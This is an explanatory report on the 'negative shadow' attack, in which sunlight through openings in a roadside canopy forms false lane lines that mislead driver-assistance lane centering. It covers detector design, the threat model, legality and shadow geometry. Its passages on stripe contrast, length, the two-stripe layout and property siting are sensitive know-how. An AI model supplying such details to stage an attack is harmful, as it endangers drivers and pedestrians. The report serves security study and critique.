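# Shadow attacks on lane detection in driver-assistance cars

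## How a driver-assistance car finds and follows its lane

A negative shadow attack misleads a car that steers itself along a lane. Sunlight passes through openings in an object beside the road, called the occluder, and leaves bright, line-shaped patches inside the object's shadow. These patches are called negative shadows. The car's lane detector, the software that marks lane lines in a camera image, may mistake them for painted lines, and the car may then steer by them. Mohajer Ansari, Salarpour and colleagues published the attack in September 2024 in *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*. Their tests included simulated drives and a physical trial on private ground, in which a Honda Civic followed the false lines into cardboard barriers.

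The study exists in several versions that differ in substance. The 2024 version named no real venue and still carried a publisher's sample text for a conference in Woodstock, New York, in June 2018. An intermediate version under the same title proposed a brightness filter as a defence and claimed that it cut the attack's success by 87%. In 2026 the group rewrote the study under a new title, dropped the filter, tested other defences and reported only limited protection from the image-processing ones. This version has a 2026 IEEE copyright line and thanks anonymous reviewers, which suggests that an IEEE conference or journal accepted it, but it doesn't name one. It is the group's current account and replaces the earlier versions where they disagree. Mert Pesé, founding director of Clemson's TigerSec Laboratory, is the last-named author. The US National Science Foundation and the BMW Group,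 through a gift, funded part of the work.

### Levels of automation and kinds of lane assistance

SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and the driver does the rest. At Level 2 the car does both, but the driver must supervise at all times and take over when something goes wrong. From Level 3 up, the car drives itself under set conditions without constant supervision.

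Mohajer Ansari and colleagues limit their claims to Levels 1 and 2. They argue that cars at higher levels also use high-definition maps that record curvature, slope and lane width, so a lane detector's mistake is less likely to end in a dangerous manoeuvre.

Lane assistance systems differ in how much they steer. Lane-departure warning only alerts the driver when the car nears a line. Lane keeping assistance adds a brief steering correction. SAE classifies both as Level 0 because neither provides sustained steering. Automated lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. It is a Level 1 function on its own and becomes part of a Level 2 system when combined with adaptive cruise control, which maintains a speed and a distance to the car ahead. Carmakers use the names loosely, and some sell lane centering as "lane keeping".

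A false line does the most harm in a lane centering system, which can keep steering towards the wrong place for as long as the line stays in view. A warning system would beep for no reason, and a lane keeping system would tug at the wheel for a moment. Tesla's Autopilot is a well-known example of automated lane centering. The negative shadow study also lists Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, although German regulators approved it as a Level 3 system, which is outside the study's scope.

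### From camera frame to steering command

A typical lane centering system works in three steps: perception, planning and control. Perception covers finding the lane lines in the current frame and tracking them over time.

The camera sees the road in perspective, so parallel lines converge towards the horizon and a metre of distant road covers far fewer pixels than a metre of near road. The software therefore converts image positions into positions on the ground, giving a bird's-eye view. A single 3×3 matrix (a homography) is enough for this conversion if the road is flat and the camera does not move on its mount. A hill or hard braking slightly violates these assumptions and shifts the result. The output is a left line and a right line, each a curve that gives a sideways position *x* for every distance *y* ahead of the car.

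Single frames are unreliable, since paint wears off and trucks and glare hide it. A tracker carries the lines from one frame to the next. It uses the car's speed, direction and steering to predict where each line should appear, then corrects the prediction with the new detection. A Kalman filter, a standard tool for this, makes the correction as follows:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (detection − prediction)

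The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1. A small *K* gives a smooth estimate that responds slowly. Suppose *K* stays at 0.2 and the detector suddenly places a line half a metre from its old position. After one frame the estimate has moved by 10 cm. After ten frames it has covered 89% of the gap (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which takes half a second at 20 frames a second. This kind of tracking suppresses an error that lasts for a frame or two, but it does much less against an error that persists, such as one caused by a stripe of sunlight, which lies still on the road just as paint does. Some trackers also reject detections that fall too far from the prediction, which helps against sudden jumps but not against a line that diverges slowly from the real one.

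The planner then chooses a path, which in the simplest design is the midline, (*x*_left + *x*_right)/2. If one line is off by 60 cm, this path shifts by 30 cm; if both lines are off by 60 cm in the same direction, it shifts by 60 cm. Practical planners also account for comfort and the car's current heading, so their paths do not follow the midline exactly.

The controller turns the path into changes in steering angle. The steering hardware limits the size of these changes, so the car cannot immediately follow an abrupt jump in the path. It starts to turn, and the next camera frame shows the road from a slightly different position. At 60 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves about 1.3 m between frames.

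A closed-loop test includes this feedback because the software's output steers the car and so changes what the camera records next. A test on stored pictures can show that a detector marks a false line, but not whether the resulting error grows or corrects itself.

### Kinds of lane detector

The oldest detectors rely on contrast. Lane paint is brighter than asphalt, so a marking has a sharp edge on each side. The Sobel operator slides a 3×3 grid of weights over the image to estimate how steeply the brightness changes across and down at each pixel. The Canny edge detector adds smoothing, thins the edges to a single pixel and keeps weak edges only where they connect to strong ones. Threshold methods are simpler and keep every pixel above a set brightness or within a set colour range. All of these methods output a black-and-white map of candidate pixels. The map does not yet group the pixels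 into lanes, and it can include the edges of kerbs and shadows as well as paint.

Curve fitting turns candidate pixels into a line. The program assumes a shape, for instance *x* = *a* + *by* + *cy*², and picks the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

Σ (*x*ᵢ − *a* − *by*ᵢ − *cy*ᵢ²)²

The program describes each lane line with three numbers, or a few more if it fits a cubic curve or a spline (a chain of short curves). The fit squares each point's distance from the curve, so a point four pixels off counts sixteen times as much as a point one pixel off. A cluster of false points can therefore bend the whole curve unless the program removes outliers first.

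Newer detectors are mostly neural networks trained on road images with the lanes already marked. One large family treats the task as segmentation, the labelling of every pixel. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021), by Xu, Ju and Wagner, describes the usual design, in which the network assigns each pixel to one of several classes, one per lane, and a parallel output marks where a lane line exists. LaneNet, the network in their experiments, takes images of 512 by 288 pixels and so labels about 147,000 pixels per frame. The system then usually fits a curve to the resulting mask; Xu and colleagues used cubic polynomials. TwinLiteNet and HybridNets, two of the three detectors in the negative shadow study, are also segmentation networks, and both mark the drivable road surface as well as the lines.

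A network can also output keypoints, a sparse set of positions along each lane boundary, instead of a full mask. Khan, Ali and colleagues trained such a network in *Lane detection using lane boundary marker network with road geometry constraints* (2020).

Anchor-based networks start with preset candidate lines, called anchors, at various positions and angles across the image. For each anchor, the network outputs a confidence score and a series of sideways shifts, one for each of a fixed set of image rows, that bend the anchor onto the marking. The program then discards low-scoring lines and merges duplicates, leaving a short list of complete lines with their scores. Working with complete lines makes it easier to bridge a stretch where another car hides the paint. CLRerNet, the third detector in the negative shadow study, is an anchor-based network. Its designers worked mainly on the confidence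 score, so that a high score would mean the line fits the marking well.

Mohajer Ansari and colleagues sort their three detectors by an older scheme. They call TwinLiteNet "feature-based", a term for edge and threshold methods, and treat the other two as a mixture of feature-based and "model-based", which refers to curve fitting. The scheme fits only loosely, because all three are trained networks and none depends on a brightness threshold set by hand. A known weakness of the older methods therefore does not automatically apply to them. Only experiments can show whether they share an intensity bias, a tendency to judge shadow by brightness alone.

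### Driving models that predict a path directly

Each of these detectors supplies lines to a separate planner, whereas an end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a path or a steering command. Developers commonly train the model on recordings of human driving to predict from each image where the car went over the next few seconds. The model can use anything in the image that helps with the prediction, including kerbs, parked cars and tyre tracks, and does not have to represent lane lines.

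If a system steers by detected lines, its planner uses a false line directly when calculating the path. In an end-to-end model, a false line matters only as far as it changes the predicted path, and any lane lines on the driver's screen may have no influence on the steering. The software in the negative shadow experiments outputs both lane lines and a path, so a picture of misplaced lines does not by itself explain why the car turned.

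Xu and colleagues use "end-to-end" in a different sense. They apply it to LaneNet because a single network takes in the image and outputs the lane lines, though it does not plan a path.

### Adversarial examples and physical attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong, usually with a change too small for a person to notice. In the standard form, the attacker starts with an image *x* and looks for a change *δ* that makes the model produce the output the attacker wants for *x* + *δ*, without changing any pixel by more than a small limit *ε*.

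Xu and colleagues ran this attack on LaneNet with *ε* at 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The real lanes in the network's output were replaced by false ones the researchers had chosen. The overlap between the false lanes and their targets, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers changed only a square patch, equivalent to about three feet by three feet on the road, the overlap fell to 0.08, even with no limit on the changes within the patch. The patch had little effect on the network's output beyond the area around it, though it could still push a detected lane off course.

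A physical attack changes the real scene that the camera records, so the attacker can't control individual pixels and has to cope with distance, viewing angle and weather. Xu and colleagues only simulated such an attack by pasting patches into stored images. In *Tricking Lane Detection*, a 2021 study of Tesla's Autopilot, Jing and colleagues added marks to camera images, fed the images to the car's lane detection module and searched for a mark that was hard for a person to see but produced a clear lane in the output. They then placed the best mark on a real surface.

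A negative shadow fits the definition of an adversarial example only loosely, because anyone who looks at the road can see the stripes. The attack depends on the driver taking them for ordinary sunlight, which makes it closer to a decoy than to an invisible disturbance.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. The LaneNet figures come from white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't use the model's internal workings, but may send the system inputs and observe its outputs, or tune the attack on other models and rely on the target making the same mistake. Mohajer Ansari and colleagues present the negative shadow as a black-box attack, arguing that lane detectors share weaknesses.

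A wrong output from one model can lead to an accident, but does not always. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 papers on attacks against autonomous vehicles and traces how failures spread from the altered input to the whole vehicle. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Fung and colleagues, 2025) points out that driving software combines learned models with control logic and other modules, and that many earlier studies showed errors in the models without establishing that harmful driving followed.

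### The test equipment

The negative shadow study tested the attack's effects on a complete driving system, openpilot 0.9.5, a late-2023 version of the open-source Level 2 software from the American company comma.ai. The software runs on the company's Comma 3X, a windscreen-mounted unit with its own cameras and processor that sends steering and acceleration commands over the car's internal network. The field trial used a Comma 3X in a 2022 Honda Civic.

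CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that renders streets, weather and traffic and calculates how a vehicle moves through them. A software bridge passes CARLA's images to openpilot and returns openpilot's commands to the simulated car, so researchers can test collisions in a closed loop without endangering anyone.

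## What the attacker is assumed to want, have and know

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, resources and knowledge of the target. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, the 2026 version of the study, sets out the group's current model. The attacker controls land beside a road and wants passing cars to leave their lane. They place an occluder with two openings on that land to cast two negative shadows. They never touch the car, its sensors or the road surface, and they don't know what software the car runs.

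### The attacker's goal and resources

The researchers list two kinds of harm. A car may cross into oncoming traffic, or it may leave the road and hit a pedestrian or an object such as a bus stop. They tested three scenarios based on these harms, in which the car goes straight when it should turn left, drifts towards an oncoming vehicle, or veers off the road to the right.

The left-turn scenario is the least typical of the three because it requires a system that attempts the turn at an intersection itself. Most lane centering systems only follow the current lane, so the driver makes these turns by hand.

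The threat model does not specify the attacker's motive, so it does not distinguish between attackers with different goals. Someone who wants to injure a particular person needs that person's car to pass at the right moment, while someone who wants to hurt strangers or embarrass a carmaker can wait for any suitable car.

The object can be a canopy or a fence. The group spent less than $250 on its field set-up, but that can't include the land, which is much harder to get. The plot must be close to the road and on the right side of it for the sun. The researchers say the attack works best where the property faces east or west and the road runs north to south. To show that suitable land is common, they cite the 2017 American Housing Survey, in which 73% of US households described their neighbourhood as suburban or rural. This figure doesn't measure how many plots have the right orientation and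 unobstructed sun, or on how many roads people use lane centering. In an appendix on sunlight, the group notes that its percentages don't estimate how many suitable sites exist.

The attacker also needs to know the layout of the road, the position of the sun and roughly which stripes fool a lane detector.

### The black-box claim

In 2024 Mohajer Ansari and colleagues argued that an attacker can ignore the differences between lane detectors because the detectors share so many techniques. They pointed to edge detection, brightness thresholds and above all removing shadows before searching for lines, a step they called "universally adopted". The group keeps this argument in the 2026 version and supports it with successful attacks on CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet.

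Those attacks were black-box in the sense that the researchers used only the detectors' outputs. A search program drew a stripe into a road image, ran all three detectors on it and scored the stripe by the extent to which they marked it as a lane line. The researchers could run the detectors repeatedly because all three are public. A real attacker would not have such access to the software in a stranger's car, so they would have to rely on transfer, which means that stripes designed on public detectors also fool the car's own software.

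Success against the three detectors is only weak evidence that the stripes would fool a detector they weren't designed on, because the search scored each stripe on its average effect across all three. A stricter test would be to design the stripes on two detectors and try them on the third, but the group doesn't report one.

The choice of stripe also matters. In a separate analysis at the strongest contrast setting, the researchers tried 2,000 stripe configurations. TwinLiteNet detected 403 of them as lane lines (about 20%), CLRerNet 263 (13%) and HybridNets 211 (11%). The researchers don't explain how they chose the 2,000, so these percentages aren't the odds a real attacker would face. But most of the stripes failed on each detector, so an attacker who knows nothing about lane detectors would need either the published results or a good deal of testing.

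The tests on openpilot are better evidence, because the search didn't use it. Stripes like those that fooled the three detectors also fooled openpilot in the simulator, on a miniature road and in the Honda Civic.

However, the researchers did adjust the attack to openpilot. Although they took the range of stripe shapes from other detectors, they arrived at the two-stripe layout by trial and error on openpilot itself. In the simulator, a single stripe never caused a crash or a lane departure, even when openpilot detected it as a lane line, because the car followed the kerb or the real marking instead. The attack began to work after the researchers added a second stripe parallel to the first. They then used the same version of openpilot on the miniature road, and what they learned there helped them design the field trial.

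This counts as a black-box attack, but it doesn't fit the stronger claim that the attacker needs no specific knowledge of the victim's software. Anyone can download openpilot and repeat the trial and error. With a carmaker's closed system, the attacker would need a similar car to experiment on, or would have to hope that two stripes also work there.

The group didn't test any carmaker's own system. In the field trial, openpilot steered the Civic instead of Honda's lane centering. The group criticises Jing and colleagues' attack on Tesla's Autopilot because it required internal camera and lane images from the car. The criticism is fair, but Jing and colleagues did get a result on a commercial system. The negative shadow study shows that stripes based on public detectors can mislead one open-source system after some adjustment. It gives no estimate of how often they would mislead a system the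 attacker had never tested.

### Choosing a victim and avoiding identification

The attacker can't choose who drives past, and the stripes affect a car's steering only if it has lane centering and the driver has switched it on. Suppose 1,000 cars pass while the stripes are visible, one in five has lane centering, and one in ten of the drivers who have it is using it at that point. Then only 20 cars are exposed. Some of those will have software that the stripes don't affect, and some drivers will correct the steering in time. These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't estimate any of these shares.

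The attack is better suited to harming strangers than a particular victim. To target one person, the attacker must know what the victim drives, when the car will pass and whether lane centering will be on, and the sun must be shining from the right direction at that moment.

The assumed location also works against the attacker. The researchers have in mind a house with a front yard, but drivers use lane centering mainly on motorways and other long, well-marked roads, and many residential streets have no lane lines. Missing lines might make a false one more convincing, as the researchers suggest, but they also give a driver less reason to switch lane centering on. A plot beside a fast rural road would suit the attacker better, though fewer people own one.

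The attacker is also fairly easy to trace. In 2024 the group argued that a lawful attack would be easier to repeat because the police would be less likely to detect and stop it. In the 2026 version it adds the qualification that "stealthiness" refers only to how noticeable the stripes are to drivers, not to whether the object is hidden or the attacker stays unidentified.

Private land keeps the attacker off the road, but it also connects them to the crash. Someone who paints a false line at night can leave unidentified, whereas a canopy stands on land with a registered owner or a known tenant. Dashcams and the cameras of driver-assistance systems may have recorded the stripes. If the object is still there, an investigator can return at the same hour on another sunny day and see them. The group describes a movable holder that would let the attacker remove the object, but neighbours and passing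 cameras may still have seen it. An attacker who used someone else's land could not be traced through its ownership, but would be trespassing, which the threat model is meant to avoid.

### The claim of a "legal gray zone"

The group's claims about whether the attack is legal vary both between papers and within them. In 2024 Mohajer Ansari and colleagues wrote that the attack "does not violate any laws or regulations", citing a page on property rights and land policy from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign-aid agency. Elsewhere in the paper they called the attack an "indirect law violation" in a legal gray zone. In the 2026 version they again put it in a "legal gray zone", but they also call it "legal" in the introduction and state in a caption that the set-up doesn't violate road laws.

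The reasoning is the same in both versions. The object stays on the attacker's property, and nobody paints the road, sticks anything to it or poses as a road worker. The object can also comply with setback rules, which limit how close to the property line an owner may build. The source for those rules is an article on a home-buying website. Neither version cites a statute on imitation road markings, the most obvious law to check.

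Setback rules cover only whether the structure may stand there. An owner who puts up a legal canopy can still commit an offence by using it to send cars off the road.

### US laws on imitation road markings

States write most traffic law in the United States, but many have followed a common model. The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Laws and Ordinances describes its *Uniform Vehicle Code and Model Traffic Ordinance* (1968) as a "specimen set" of laws for state legislatures to use as a guide. The code has no legal force until a state adopts its wording. The committee suspended operations in 2008, and the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (2021) has since taken over the chapter on the rules of the road.

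Section 11-205 in older editions of the code deals with unauthorised signs, signals and markings. The Florida Statutes, in *Display of unauthorized signs, signals or markings* (2024), follow it closely. Nobody may "place, maintain or display" an unauthorised sign, signal, marking or device "upon or in view of any highway" if it does any of the following:

- imitates or resembles an official traffic-control device;
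- attempts to direct the movement of traffic;
- hides an official device or interferes with its effectiveness.

South Carolina, where Clemson University is, has nearly the same rule in its Code of Laws, under *Unauthorized signs, signals, or devices prohibited* (2018). A copy of the state's statutes cited as current for 2026 has the same text.

The model code's ban extends to private land because it covers what is "in view of" a highway as well as what is on one. The code defines a highway as the full width between the boundary lines of a publicly maintained road, so a canopy in a front yard isn't on the highway, but it can easily be in view of it. The code also makes an exception for signs on private land beside a road if they give useful directions and nobody could mistake them for official signs. This exception would be unnecessary if the ban didn't cover private land.

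The law also protects lane lines from imitation. The model code's definition of an official traffic-control device includes markings that a public authority has placed to regulate, warn or guide traffic.

It is less clear from the wording whether a patch of sunlight counts as a "marking" or "device". A defence lawyer could argue that the defendant placed only a canopy, which resembles nothing official, and that the stripe on the road is only sunlight. A prosecutor could reply that the ban also covers displaying a marking, and that the defendant used the canopy to display a false lane line on the road. The prosecutor's reading seems more natural when the openings in the canopy were cut to imitate lane paint.

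Resemblance raises a further difficulty because the attack is supposed to look like a lane line to software and like ordinary sunlight to a driver. If a court judges resemblance by what people see, the attacker can answer a charge of imitation by showing that drivers don't mistake the stripes for a lane line. New York's law may be more helpful to a prosecutor. The version that the New York State Senate publishes as *Display of unauthorized signs, signals, or markings* (2014) also covers anything "likely to be construed as" an official device, without specifying whether a person or software must construe it that way.

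A prosecutor could avoid this problem by relying on the Florida and South Carolina bans on attempts to direct traffic, which don't require the stripe to resemble anything. By the study's definition, the attacker wants to change where cars go. In Illinois, a prosecutor could use the section on unauthorised markings, which also covers a device that "interferes with the movement of traffic", as FindLaw reproduces it in *Display of Unauthorized Signs, Signals or Markings*.

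Other laws are more compatible with the group's claim. The South Dakota Legislature's *Unauthorized signs, markers, and signals prohibited*, which dates from 1929, mentions a "light" that imitates an official marker, but it applies only to things that someone erects or maintains "upon any highway". The canopy stands beside the highway, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the attacker maintained the stripe of light on the road itself. By contrast, an Illinois municipal ordinance published on eCode360 names lights and reflectors and also applies to anything in view of a street.

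The gray-zone claim is strongest when shadows are compared with damage to official markings. South Carolina's *Interference with traffic-control devices or railroad signs or signals prohibited* (2019) makes it a felony to wilfully alter, deface or remove an official device without authority. The penalties include up to five years in prison and the loss of a driving licence for at least five years. Painting over a lane line would fall under this law, but a negative shadow probably would not, because it leaves the paint unchanged.

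The police would also find it hard to tell an attack from a garden structure. A slatted pergola can cast bright lines on a road by accident, and no legislature is likely to have meant to ban pergolas. The police would need evidence of purpose, such as openings that match lane paint or a record of tests with driving software, and they may have no reason to look for it until a car crashes. New York lets them act earlier against a prohibited sign, signal or marking. Under the same section, as it stands in the New York Consolidated Laws in 2026, these are public nuisances that any police officer may remove without notice. The removal clause omits the word "device", so the power to take down a canopy may depend on whether the stripe counts as a marking.

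### Section 22A and endangerment offences

In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to do any of three things intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause: cause anything to be on or over a road, interfere with a motor vehicle, trailer or cycle, or interfere "directly or indirectly" with traffic equipment. The offence applies only if a reasonable person would see an obvious danger of injury or of serious damage to property. It doesn't require a crash, and the maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

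It is again unclear how these words apply to light. A canopy that overhangs the carriageway is clearly "over a road", but one that stays within the garden isn't, and a court would have to decide whether a patch of sunlight is a thing that someone has caused to be on the road. Interference with a motor vehicle most naturally suggests tampering with it, and this attacker never touches the car. Interference with traffic equipment may fit better. That term includes anything a highway authority has lawfully placed on a road, which should cover painted lines, and indirect interference is enough. The attacker makes the real lines ineffective without altering them, though the defence could answer that they work as well as before for anyone who looks at them.

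Two bright stripes on a sunny road could satisfy the test of obvious danger, even though most people would see nothing dangerous in them. The section requires the court to consider circumstances that the accused knew about, as well as those they could be expected to know. An attacker who has watched a lane centering system follow such stripes knows why they are dangerous, and a court would judge the danger with that knowledge in mind.

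General endangerment offences avoid most of these questions because they concern the risk to people, not how it is created. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US criminal law, makes it an offence to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". New York has a similar offence of reckless endangerment, which is more serious if the conduct shows a depraved indifference to human life and creates a grave risk of death. Neither law depends on whether the stripe is a marking, whether the canopy resembles a sign or who owns the land.

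The prosecution would still have to prove that the risk was real and that the defendant knew about it. Under New York's law, it might struggle if few cars with lane centering used the road. If there were a crash, the defence could blame the driver, who should have been supervising the car, but this is a poor excuse because the attacker is counting on the driver to make a mistake.

The attacker in the study wants the car to leave its lane, which goes well beyond recklessness. If the attacker intends a head-on collision and someone dies, the likely charge is murder or manslaughter, and a failed attempt could still be a serious crime. The legal gray zone mainly concerns which traffic offence applies, so it offers little protection to someone who deliberately steers a stranger's car into oncoming traffic.

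## How sunlight and shade form a false lane line

The occluder darkens a stretch of road but leaves two strips of it in full sun. These strips are no brighter than any other sunlit asphalt and stand out only because the road around them is dark. White paint stands out because it reflects more light than asphalt does, but a sunlit strip and a painted line can look the same in a camera image.

### Light and reflectance

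The brightness of a surface depends on its illumination, which is the amount of light that falls on it, and its reflectance, which is the share of that light it sends back. The Retinex model multiplies the two at every point of an image:

*I* = *L* × *R*

Here *I* is the brightness, *L* the illumination and *R* the reflectance, which lies between 0 and 1. Edwin Land proposed Retinex in 1964 as a theory of human colour vision. *Retinex at 50* (2017) explains that the name also refers to an image-processing method for making better reproductions.

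A shadow lowers the illumination *L* but does not change the surface's reflectance *R*. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* represents this with a factor *A*, the share of the original light that still reaches the surface. Shadow-removal software tries to estimate *A* and reverse its effect.

Suppose asphalt has a reflectance of 0.1 and white paint 0.5, and shade cuts the light to a fifth (*A* = 0.2). With the light in the shade set to 1, the model gives these brightnesses:

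| Surface | In shade (*L* = 1) | In sun (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (*R* = 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| White paint (*R* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Sunlit asphalt and shaded paint both have a brightness of 0.5, five times that of the shaded asphalt around them. A real line outside the shadow is much brighter, at 2.5.

Painted lines stand out less as a road ages, but the contrast of a negative shadow stays the same. Paint and the asphalt beside it receive the same light, so their contrast depends on how much of it each reflects, and asphalt becomes paler with age. *Measurement of Retroreflection from Road Surfaces and Lane Markings* (1999) reports that the luminance factor of dense asphalt, its brightness relative to a perfect white surface in the same light, rises five- to sixfold as the road ages. In a negative shadow, the asphalt is the same inside and outside the sunlit stripe, so the contrast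 depends on the difference in light.

The reflectances in the table are round numbers for illustration, and real ones vary widely. If an aged road has a reflectance of 0.1 after a five- to sixfold rise, it started at about 0.02. In the same measurements, wetting a used road cut its luminance factor to about a quarter, which would bring 0.1 down to 0.025. The simple product leaves out the mirror-like reflection from a wet road.

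The group's images offer a rough check on the fivefold difference in light. Its search program drew each stripe by raising *L*\*, a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The researchers found that an increase of 25 best matched the average difference between sunlit and shaded areas. As McCann, Vonikakis and Rizzi (2022), in *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions*, note, *L*\* follows the cube root of luminance, the physical measure of brightness. An increase of 25 therefore multiplies the luminance by

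((*L*\* + 41) / (*L*\* + 16))³

where *L*\* is the lightness of the shaded road. The result is 4.9 for a dark road with an *L*\* of 20 and 3.0 for a paler one with an *L*\* of 40, so a fivefold difference is at the upper end of what the group's figure implies. The researchers also tested increases from 5 to 30, which correspond to ratios of about 1.4 to 4.5 on a road with an *L*\* of 30. They matched these settings to daytime scenes in the CARLA simulator, not to measurements of real roads.

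A camera also changes the brightness ratio. *DI-Retinex* (2024) points out that the classic model neglects digital imaging errors, including those from rounding brightness to a limited number of steps and compressing its range. Lenses add glare, which McCann and colleagues describe as a transfer of light from bright parts of a scene to dark ones. Compression and glare both reduce the contrast between a sunlit stripe and the shade around it, so the ratio can be smaller in the image than on the road.

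### Why an image doesn't settle the question

Recovering illumination and reflectance from brightness alone is impossible. *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination* calls this an ill-posed problem, because innumerable combinations of the two give the same brightness. For example, a brightness of 0.5 could be the product of an illumination of 5 and a reflectance of 0.1, or of an illumination of 1 and a reflectance of 0.5.

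A program therefore needs an assumption about what surfaces and light usually look like. Land and John McCann used an influential one in 1971. According to *Intrinsic Image Decomposition via Structure-Preserving Image Smoothing and Material Recognition*, they attributed large brightness gradients to changes in reflectance and small ones to shading. This assumption works well for a painted wall where the light fades gradually from one side to the other.

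Under Land and McCann's rule, an abrupt change in brightness is treated as a change in the surface. The rule fails at the edge of a hard shadow, where the light changes abruptly but the surface doesn't. A negative shadow, which is a stripe of sunlight bordered by shade, has two parallel edges like a painted line. A program that strictly followed the rule would treat both edges as changes in the surface and interpret the stripe as paint. A trained lane detector does not have to follow this rule, but the example shows how sunlight can imitate a marking without matching its brightness.

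Colour could also help a detector tell a sunlit stripe from a painted one. The blue sky lights the shaded road, so the shade is slightly bluer than the sunlit stripe, whereas white paint and grey asphalt under the same light have nearly the same hue. Many programs don't use this difference. *WREN* (2026), for example, uses a version of Retinex in which the illumination is the same in every colour channel. The stripes in the group's search lacked the colour difference, because the program raised the lightness of the road underneath and kept its colour.

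### How far the shadow reaches

The group calculates the length of a canopy's shadow, *SL*, as follows:

*SL* = *h* / tan(*ALT*) + *L*_canopy cos(*AZ* − *θ*)

The canopy has length *L*_canopy and is mounted at height *h* on a building. *ALT* is the sun's altitude (its angle above the horizon), and *AZ* is the sun's azimuth (its compass bearing). The group defines *θ* as the canopy's orientation relative to the road. But *θ* must also be a compass bearing for the subtraction to make sense, so the formula works as written only if the road runs north to south.

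In the group's example, a 5 m canopy is mounted 10 m above the ground and points towards the sun. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, the shadow length *SL* is 10 + 5 = 15 m. When the sun is at 10°, *SL* is 56.7 + 5, or about 62 m. The group concludes that a short canopy can produce a shadow tens of metres long.

The arithmetic is correct, but *SL* measures how far the shadow reaches from the building, not how long a stripe inside it can be. The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel, so a point at height *h* casts its shadow *h*/tan(*ALT*) away from the spot directly below it, on the side opposite the sun. All points on a level canopy are at the same height, so their shadows shift by the same distance in the same direction. On level ground, the canopy's shadow therefore has the same length, width and orientation as the canopy.

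By the same rule, an opening in the canopy produces a stripe as long as the opening. In the low-sun example, the building shades roughly the first 57 m and the canopy adds 5 m at the far end, so no opening in that canopy could produce a stripe longer than 5 m. A level slot in an upright fence beside the road also produces a stripe as long as the slot, although the slot's height changes the stripe's width.

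The group used stripes 25 to 35 m long in its simulated drives. A level canopy would need openings that long to produce them, so it would have to be at least five times as long as the canopy in the example.

The shadow's direction causes another difficulty. The group recommends a property that faces east or west beside a north–south road. When the sun is in the east or west, the height term in the formula extends the shadow across the road but adds nothing to its length along the road, the direction of a lane line. The group's 45° example is set at solar noon, when the sun over the mainland United States is due south and shadows point north. A house beside a north–south road would then cast its shadow parallel to the road, mostly onto its own plot or a neighbour's.

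The 2024 version, *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection*, used a different formula, in which the second term was *L* sin(*θ*)/sin(*ALT*), with *θ* measured from the vertical. For an object that lies flat, this makes the object's own contribution grow as the sun sinks, which contradicts parallel projection. The paper gave an example of a 10 m object at a height of 10 m whose shadow reached 205 m on a December afternoon. If the object lay flat, the old formula implies a sun altitude of about 5.6°. The 2026 formula gives about 112 m for the same sun, so it corrects a large error, though it still measures reach.

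### The stripe in the field trial

In the field trial, a Honda Civic followed two negative shadows into cardboard barriers. The canopy used to make them was 12.5 m long and 1.2 m wide, but the stripes were reportedly about 18.5 m long. If the canopy and the ground were level, the stripes could not have been longer than 12.5 m, which leaves about 6 m unexplained.

The group most likely reported the reach of the shadow as the length of the stripe. It describes *SL* as "equivalent to the NS length" and calculates it as 18.26 m. The canopy's height is unclear because the group describes it as 2.95 m above a nearby building. If the canopy was 2.95 m above the road and pointed towards the sun, the formula gives 18.26 m at a sun altitude of about 27°, which is plausible for 10 a.m. on a winter day at Clemson's latitude.

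A sloping canopy could also have stretched the stripe, but with the sun at 27°, one end would have had to be roughly 3 m higher than the other. The group mentioned no slope in the canopy or the ground.

The missing 6 m doesn't affect the trial's outcome, because a 12.5 m stripe would still be longer than 10 m, the length above which all three lane detectors consistently accepted suitably shaped stripes. The shorter length would matter to anyone using the trial to confirm the shadow formula or estimate how small a canopy could be.

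Parallel projection also limits the distance between the two stripes. Both openings were in a canopy 1.2 m wide, so a level canopy would have cast the stripes less than 1.2 m apart. The test lane was 1.6 m wide between its markings, while the group gives 3.6 m for a typical US street. The trial therefore didn't show that a canopy could cast two stripes as far apart as the lines of an ordinary lane.

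The miniature road can't be used to test the sunlight formula either, because it was lit by a lamp. Rays from a nearby lamp spread out and enlarge a shadow. Openings 42 cm long produced stripes about 64 cm long, an increase of roughly half. The parallel rays of sunlight would not cause this increase if the canopy were level.

### Blurred edges

The group gives no figures for how much a stripe's edges blur or how fast the stripe moves, so the calculations of both below are this report's own.

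The sun appears in the sky as a disc about 0.53° wide. Near the edge of a shadow, the occluder hides only part of the disc, so the road changes gradually from shade to full sun. The width of this transition depends on the distance *d* that the light travels from the opening to the road:

blur = *d* × 0.00925

The sun appears 0.53° (0.00925 radians) wide, so each blurred edge of the sunlit stripe widens by just over 9 mm for every metre between the opening and the road. At 13 m, each blurred edge is 12 cm wide. If the opening is also 12 cm wide, the two blurred edges meet in the middle of the stripe. Beyond 13 m, with an opening this wide, no part of the stripe receives light from the whole sun.

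These figures apply to an opening that points towards the sun. If the opening runs across the sun's direction, the slanting light passes through a narrower gap, so the fully lit core disappears at a shorter distance.

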